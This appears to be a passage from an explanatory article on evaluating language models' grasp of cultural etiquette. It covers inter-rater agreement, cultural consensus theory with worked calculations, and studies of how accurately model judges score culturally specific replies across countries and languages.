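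The published counts show two different reasons for low kappa scores. In Sepedi, a South African language, the two evaluators agreed on whether a sentence was typical in 96% of cases, but the counts give a kappa of only about 0.07. Both evaluators found nearly every sentence typical, so they would have agreed about 96% of the time by chance. In Igbo, a Nigerian language, the evaluators differed on which sentences were strange. One set of ratings had 148 sentences marked as strange and the other had 1,328, with 61 in common. Two unrelated sets of these sizes would have had about 53 in common.

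This doesn't mean that Igbo speakers lack shared norms. The question combined three different problems, and the sentences came from an English reasoning test about invented people who, for example, disagree about a song. Few of the sentences involved etiquette. Alhanai and colleagues also struggled to find experienced workers for several languages and could not control which dialect the workers spoke.

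### Estimating knowledge without an answer key

When natives disagree, a researcher may want to know whose answers to trust. Cultural consensus theory, which Romney, Weller and Batchelder proposed in 1986, estimates how much each person knows about a culture from how often people agree with one another. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) compares this to working out the answer key to a test while grading the people who took it.

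In the simplest version, people answer true/false questions about their culture, such as whether a guest should refuse the first offer of tea. A person's competence is the probability that they know the answer. If they don't know it, they guess, and are right half the time. Suppose two people have competence a and b. Both know the answer with probability ab, and then they agree. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they agree half the time. The probability that they agree is therefore:

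ab + (1 − ab)/2

Two people with a competence of 0.8 both know the answer with probability 0.64, so they agree with probability 0.64 + 0.18 = 0.82. If one has a competence of 0.8 and the other 0.3, both know the answer with probability 0.24, so they agree with probability 0.24 + 0.38 = 0.62.

A researcher who knows only how often people agree can work backwards. Rearranging the formula gives ab = 2 × agreement − 1. Suppose Ali and Bita agree on 82% of the questions, and each agrees with Carl on 62%. The products of their competences are then 0.64 for Ali and Bita, 0.24 for Ali and Carl, and 0.24 for Bita and Carl. Multiplying the two products that include Ali and dividing by the one that doesn't gives the square of Ali's competence:

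a² = (0.64 × 0.24) ÷ 0.24 = 0.64

Ali's competence is therefore 0.8, and dividing the other products by 0.8 gives 0.8 for Bita and 0.3 for Carl. The calculation doesn't use the correct answers to the questions.

This method requires many questions. Each participant in the taarof experiment answered 30. With that number, an agreement of 62% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the product of 0.24 would have a standard error of about 0.18, which is too large for us to conclude much about Carl.

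The method then estimates the answer key by giving more weight to the answers of more competent people. Someone with a competence of 0.8 is right 90% of the time, counting lucky guesses, so the odds that they are correct are 9 to 1. Someone with a competence of 0.3 is right 65% of the time, which gives odds of about 1.86 to 1. Suppose one person with a competence of 0.8 says "true" and three with a competence of 0.3 say "false". If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds are 9 to 1.86³, or about 9 to 6.4, in favour of "true".

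With larger groups, researchers look for the set of competences that best reproduces the whole table of agreement between pairs. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) applies the theory to language models this way and scales the scores so that the respondents closest to the consensus get about 1. A score near 1 therefore means that a respondent is among the most typical of the group, even if the group knows little. Because the scaling ignores whether answers agree with the consensus or oppose it, a respondent who consistently gave the opposite answers could also get a high score.

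### When outsiders share a rule

The theory treats the consensus answer as correct, as *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) points out. That is reasonable if everyone is trying to recall the same norms and those who don't know them guess independently. Outsiders often apply the manners they grew up with instead of guessing. If those manners are similar, outsiders will agree with one another as often as experts would. In the taarof experiment, non-Iranians agreed among themselves as often as heritage speakers did, but matched the answer key less often.

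Suppose twelve Canadians and three Iranians answer true/false questions about etiquette in Iran. The Iranians answer by Iranian norms and the Canadians by Canadian norms, each with a competence of 0.8. The two sets of norms give the same answer to half of the questions. Two people from the same country agree 82% of the time. A Canadian and an Iranian agree 82% of the time where the norms coincide and 18% where they conflict, or 50% overall, which is no better than chance.

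The standard check for this problem compares how much of the agreement the two strongest shared patterns account for. If the strongest accounts for more than three times as much as the second strongest, researchers conclude that the group has a single culture. In this example, the strength of each pattern is proportional to the number of people who follow it, so the ratio is 12 ÷ 3 = 4 and the group passes. The method gives each Canadian a competence of 0.8 and each Iranian a competence of 0, and produces an answer key to Canadian etiquette.

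The check becomes even less useful when the norms are more alike. If they matched on three-quarters of the questions, the ratio would rise to about 6. The Canadians would still score about 0.8, but the Iranians, the only people who knew the subject, would score about 0.5 and look like mediocre informants.

Language models can also pass the check with little knowledge of local norms. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) describes a test in which a model answered 310 moral dilemmas as four different people from each of 20 countries. With Qwen2.5-7B, the four characters agreed with one another about 95% of the time and passed the check for all 20 countries, with a typical ratio of 23. The paper uses this result to confirm that the characters were not four unrelated caricatures. The result is not evidence that the model knows each country's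 norms, because all four characters come from the same model and will tend to share its errors.

Newer versions of the theory allow for more than one answer key. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* uses one of these versions, and *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) deals with groups that have no single consensus. A method like this could separate the Canadians from the Iranians, but agreement alone can't show which group's answers describe Iran. To determine that, the researcher has to know where people grew up or have some answers from another source.

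Asking people to predict one another's answers could also help. Iranians who live in Canada may expect most Canadians in the group to say that a guest can accept the first offer, while the Canadians may not realise that anyone would disagree. If the group predicts on average that 8% will say "refuse", and 20% do, then "refuse" is more popular than expected. That would suggest that a minority knows something the majority doesn't, although a minority with a shared mistake could produce the same result.

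### Natives who disagree

Low agreement among natives may be due to carelessness or an unclear question, but it can also mean that a country has several norms. Suppose that 90% of people in a country's north think guests should take off their shoes, but only 10% in the south do. Two raters from the same region agree 82% of the time, and two from different regions agree 18% of the time. In a large pool with equal numbers from each region, two randomly chosen raters agree 50% of the time. A researcher who had not recorded the raters' regions would think they were answering at random.

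Parrish and colleagues list religion, ethnicity, dialect, class, region and generation among the differences within the places they studied. They propose recruiting raters from different states in India and different communities in Singapore, and reporting a range of opinion instead of one correct label. Their current panel can't show this range well. All the Hindi and Tamil raters in India were Hindu, for example, and only the small group who rated in English included Muslims and a Catholic.

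Panels often overrepresent young, educated people. *JuICE* recruited mainly from university communities. Of its South Korean annotators, 80% were under 25 and 90% were women, while 93% of its Bangladeshi annotators were men. A mostly young panel might mark an older person's manners as an error. This could matter for taarof, since in Pourmohammadi's study Iranians in their twenties used it less than older people did.

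A model may also miss disagreement that natives would report. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer as an Iranian, it strongly agreed that young bachelors are discouraged from living alone, while Iranian raters were divided. When asked to answer as a Chinese person, GPT-4o mostly disagreed that working all the time is bad, but Chinese raters moderately agreed. The researchers note that many younger people in China have turned against working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week.

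How researchers deal with disagreement affects what goes into the answer key. Suppose 30% of natives find a certain remark rude, and the raters are a random selection of natives who judge independently. The chance that the remark ends up labelled as a mistake depends on the rule:

| Rule | Used by | Chance of a "mistake" label |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two raters must object | *JuICE* | 9% |
| At least two of three must object | Parrish and colleagues | 22% |
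| One objection out of two is enough | Alhanai and colleagues | 51% |

The first rule gives a reliable list of errors but leaves out most things that only some natives mind. The last catches more of these but lets one unusual rater decide. Weidinger and colleagues instead brought in a third rater when two were at least two steps apart on the four-point scale. The third rater read the others' reasons and gave a separate judgment. All three ratings stayed in the data, so anyone using them can still see the disagreement. Keeping etiquette ratings this way would make it possible to tell a user that some people will mind and others won't.

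### What outsiders can add

Outsiders are poor judges of whether a reply follows a local norm they have never encountered, but they can help with other tasks, such as deciding which norms are distinctive. Liu and colleagues asked raters how specific each rule was to their own country, which nobody can answer well without knowing other countries. The raters had lived abroad, which probably helped them answer this question, although it was a drawback when they judged accuracy.

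Outsiders can also draw attention to customs that insiders follow without thinking. Lin and colleagues translated questions from one country into English and showed them to annotators from other countries, who used them as models for questions about their own. In their hypothetical example, a Chinese question about getting a visa for Hong Kong leads a French annotator to write about Belgian work permits. The same method could work for manners. Someone who takes off their shoes indoors without thinking of it as a rule may recognise it as one after reading about a country where guests keep them on.

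Researchers can also use outsiders' answers to test the questions. If outsiders can answer a question correctly without help, it doesn't require local knowledge. Non-Iranians, for example, usually answered correctly when taarof was out of place. Researchers could set such questions aside before comparing countries.

Outsiders are often the ones asking for advice about etiquette. A native can check whether the advice is correct, but may not notice that it is incomplete, because natives fill in the rest from experience. For example, the advice "Refuse politely at first" would look fine to most Iranians, but a visitor would also want to know how many times to refuse and how to tell when the host's offer is sincere.

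## Language models as judges of etiquette

Native raters are slow and expensive to recruit, so language models now do much of the scoring, including in several of the etiquette tests described above. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of this practice, gives several reasons for its appeal: model judges are fast and cheap, older automatic measures have known faults, and researchers believe the judges agree closely with people. That belief rests mostly on tests in English. The survey found 650 papers in a large archive of language research that mention model judges, but only 33 used them to evaluate text in several languages or in languages with little training text. Many of these studies relied on a single judge.

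### Checking a key and judging unaided

GPT-4 agreed with the researchers on 94% of a small sample when it marked the taarof replies, but it had an answer key to compare each reply with. A developer who wants to rate a chatbot's everyday advice usually has no key, so the judge has to know the custom. High agreement with people when marking against a key is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge replies without one.

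Judges can also make mistakes when they are given an answer key. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) changed the reference answers and found that judges often failed to follow the supplied answer when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. The experiment covered only question answering, but the same problem could affect judgments of etiquette, especially where the local rule is the opposite of the usual one.

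*TARAZ* compared two ways of checking short Persian answers against a list of accepted ones. Three members of the research team marked 70 of GPT-5's answers to questions about everyday life in Iran. GPT-5, judging its own answers, agreed with the majority of the three 82.4% of the time. A much simpler similarity measure agreed with the majority 95.1% of the time. This measure represents the meaning of each text as a list of 768 numbers and accepts an answer if its cosine similarity to any accepted answer is above 0.85.

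GPT-5 was mostly too strict, rejecting nine answers that people accepted and accepting three that they rejected. Since people marked over 85% of the answers correct, a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with them more often. The similarity measure's lead over GPT-5 is less certain because the two were probably not tested on exactly the same answers. The published percentages correspond to agreement with people on 56 of 68 answers for GPT-5 and 58 of 61 for the similarity measure. If the measure had been wrong on all seven missing answers, its agreement would have been 85%.

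The study also has 535 questions about Iranian social norms, such as bargaining in a bazaar, but the similarity scores it reports for them can't be right. For 14 of the 15 models, the similarity score is exactly 5 percentage points above the GPT-5 judge's score. One similarity score, 46.682%, would mean that a model answered 249.75 questions correctly. The evidence for the similarity measure therefore comes from questions about everyday facts rather than etiquette.

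*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that models rating one answer at a time without an answer key tended to give scores close to the top of the scale. Their ratings also varied when they rated the same answer ten times. Even the most stable models gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time.

### Errors that native readers find

*JuICE*, published in May 2026, tests the judging of longer texts without an answer key. Three language models wrote 1,050 replies to everyday requests for stories, ideas and how-to advice. The replies about the United States were in English, and those about South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh were in both English and the country's main language. This gave seven combinations of country and language, with 150 replies each.

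Two of the 44 native annotators and two models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, then marked cultural and linguistic errors in each reply. Next, the native annotators checked each other's marks and the models' marks. The researchers kept an error only if every native annotator who checked it agreed, which left 7,470 errors.

Finally, the researchers asked models to find the errors without seeing the list. A flagged passage counted as a match if it overlapped sufficiently with a listed error. These are the results for six of the judges:

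| Judge | Listed errors missed | Flagged passages that matched no listed error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66% | 41% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 62% | 80% |

The last column probably exaggerates how many errors the judges invented. When native annotators checked the errors that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had marked, they accepted 84% to 93% of them on average, depending on the country and language. Some of the unmatched passages may therefore be real errors that nobody marked in the first stage. But the annotators also saw the models' explanations, which may have persuaded them to accept as errors passages they would not otherwise have minded.

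The middle column may be too favourable to the judges, because models helped to find the errors. When the researchers counted only errors that people had found, every judge missed at least 52% of them.

Judges were best at finding language mistakes and factual errors. They were worst at noticing when a reply left out something essential, and even the six best judges found only 19% to 31% of these omissions. In one such reply, a football fan in a Seoul sports bar holds a soda, although beer with fried chicken is the norm during big matches. Many breaches of etiquette, such as accepting an offer too quickly, are similarly hard to spot because they involve no false statement.

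Giving the judge a written norm solves only part of the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether 210 of the replies fitted a documented custom related to the request. The 98 replies that passed still contained an average of 6.1 listed errors, compared with 8.6 in those that failed. When the prompt explained the kinds of cultural error and gave examples, Gemma 4 31B found 39% of the errors instead of 34%, but the share of its flagged passages that matched a listed error fell from 60% to 52%.

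### Differences by country and language

The F1 score combines missed errors and unmatched passages into one number, where 1 would be perfect. Averaged over 14 judges, the scores were:

| Country | Replies in English | Replies in the main local language |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.21 | (same) |
| South Korea | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Indonesia | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Bangladesh | 0.34 | 0.42 |

The judges did worst on the American replies, and their scores do not fall with distance from the United States. But this doesn't mean that models understand Bangladesh better than the United States, and the researchers warn against comparing countries this way.

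One reason is that F1 rises with the number of errors to find. The list has 4.4 errors per American reply and 11.6 per Bengali reply. A judge that found half of the errors everywhere and wrongly flagged five passages per reply would have an F1 of 0.38 on the American replies and 0.52 on the Bengali ones, although it would be equally good at both.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 4 31B also found a smaller share of the American errors (20%) than of the Bengali ones (44%). The researchers note that more of the American errors depended on interpretation (50% compared with 36%). On average, though, judges were only 3 to 10 percentage points worse at finding such errors. If Gemma is typical, the larger share of these errors in the American set would explain less than 2 points of the 24-point gap.

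Who found the errors may matter more. In the American replies, people marked 2.4 errors per reply in the first stage and Gemini 3 Pro marked 1.6. In the Bengali replies, people marked 2.9 and Gemini 3 Pro marked 9.5. An error that one model has found is probably easier for other models to find, so the Bengali list may make the judges look better than they are.

The language of the reply had a modest effect within countries. In South Korea and Indonesia, judges found a larger share of the errors in English replies. In Bangladesh, this was true only of errors that required interpretation. Models developed for Korean or Indonesian did not outperform the best general models, even in those languages.

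### African communities and languages

In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), Ochieng, Ali and colleagues asked 19 people from five African communities to score a total of 199 illustrated stories about living with diabetes. Each person rated how well stories about their own community fitted its culture, on a scale from 0 to 100. Five model judges then scored the same stories with the same instructions.

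| Community | Agreement among native readers (1 is perfect) | Correlation between judges and native readers |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa, Nigeria | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.80 |
| Luo, Kenya | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Kikuyu, Kenya | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.50 to 0.64 |
| AmaXhosa, South Africa | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.26 to 0.40 |
| Xichangana, Mozambique | 0.33 | 0.39 to 0.51 |

Luo and Kikuyu readers both live in Kenya, so a national measure of distance such as CFst can't explain why the judges followed one group's scores better than the other's. Disagreement among readers can't explain the poor results for AmaXhosa either, because Luo readers agreed with one another about as much as AmaXhosa readers did.

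A judge can also rank stories fairly well but give them the wrong scores. Xichangana readers gave the Xichangana stories an average of 24.5, while the judges' averages were 35 to 45 points higher. One reader objected that nobody would keep a hat on during a hospital consultation, where wearing one is considered disrespectful. Two of the judges scored the Kikuyu stories 14 to 16 points lower than the readers did.

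Judges were also too harsh in *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), in which Belay, Nahin and colleagues compared native speakers' scores with GPT-5.2's on 100 samples of language-teaching material covering Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Lingala, Oromo, Somali, Swahili, Tigrinya, Yoruba and Zulu. Native speakers usually gave higher scores than GPT-5.2, especially for teaching quality and for linguistic and cultural accuracy. The differences were larger for Yoruba and Zulu, and smaller for how naturally the text read. The lessons are in English and aimed at beginners, so they touch on etiquette only occasionally, such as when explaining a polite form of address.

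### When the judge makes the same mistake

A judge that learned from the same text as the model it scores may have the same gaps. If both have learned that a guest can accept tea straight away, the model will give the wrong advice about Iran and the judge will approve it. Such shared errors could hide an effect of cultural distance. Let a be the share of replies that natives would accept, s the share of those that the judge approves, and f the share of unacceptable replies that it also approves. The measured score is then:

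score = a × s + (1 − a) × f

Suppose 90% of a model's replies about a culturally close country are acceptable, and 60% of its replies about a distant one. A language model judging these replies approves 95% of the acceptable ones in both cases. It approves 20% of the bad replies about the close country, but 60% of those about the distant one because it shares the first model's misconceptions. The measured scores would be 87.5% and 81%, a gap of 6.5 points when the real gap is 30.

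The clearest example of a model judging too leniently comes from Nigeria. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues had an Igbo linguist and Gemini 2.0 Flash score 1,238 answers by seven other models on a scale from 0 to 2. The questions covered six subjects, including etiquette. The linguist and Gemini gave similar average scores for language quality (1.49 and 1.58), but for cultural accuracy the linguist's average was 0.05 and Gemini's was 0.57. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.83 for language quality and 0.11 for cultural accuracy.

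When Gemini 2.0 Flash, the judge, answered the questions itself, the linguist rated only 26% of its answers fully correct, so it often lacked the knowledge it needed to judge. But the linguist was the only human rater, and gave each answer the same score for accuracy and cultural richness, although these were meant to be separate criteria. Another linguist might have been less severe, and a newer model might judge better.

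Using several judges helps less if they make the same mistakes, as models tended to do when they estimated American norms. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) similarly warns that model judges can agree with one another without agreeing with people. On one set of cultural questions, five judges' agreement with people about how well an answer did its task was 88% as high as people's agreement with one another. On two more subjective criteria, it was 58% and 66% as high.

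These studies show that judges can be too lenient about distant cultures, but the results for Kikuyu stories and the ten-language comparison show that they can also be too harsh. None of the studies establishes that shared training text caused the leniency. For example, the linguist's scores can't show whether Gemini 2.0 Flash approved mistakes it would have made itself or was simply generous.

### Using a native-rated sample

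Researchers could measure how much a judge's leniency distorts its scores by having natives rate a sample of the replies. The sample has to be random and include replies that the judge approved, because checking only the ones it flagged would not uncover the breaches of etiquette it missed. The natives should also rate the replies before seeing the judge's verdict or reasons.

In the example above, suppose natives rate 200 replies about each country. They would reject about 80 replies about the distant country, and the judge would have approved 48 of these, or 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 70%. For the nearby country, they would reject only about 20, of which the judge would have approved four. That is 20%, with an interval of about 8% to 42%. Even this small sample would show that the judge was more lenient about the distant country. Researchers could then correct its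 scores by rearranging the formula:

a = (score − f) ÷ (s − f)

For the distant country, this gives (0.81 − 0.60) ÷ (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.60, the true share of acceptable replies.

To test for shared error, researchers could have the judge answer each question itself before it scores anyone else. Among the replies that natives rejected, they could then compare how often the judge approved those that made its own mistake and those that made a different one. If the judge approved 70% of the matching mistakes but only 30% of the others, general leniency could not explain the difference.

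The result would still depend on which natives did the rating. *Jury Duty* (2026) recommends comparing a judge with several cultural groups, since high agreement with one group doesn't show how well it matches another. Neither telling the judge to adopt a cultural role nor showing it examples of a group's ratings removed these differences. *Jury Duty* also warns that when developers train new models on a judge's scores, the new models can pick up its cultural leanings.
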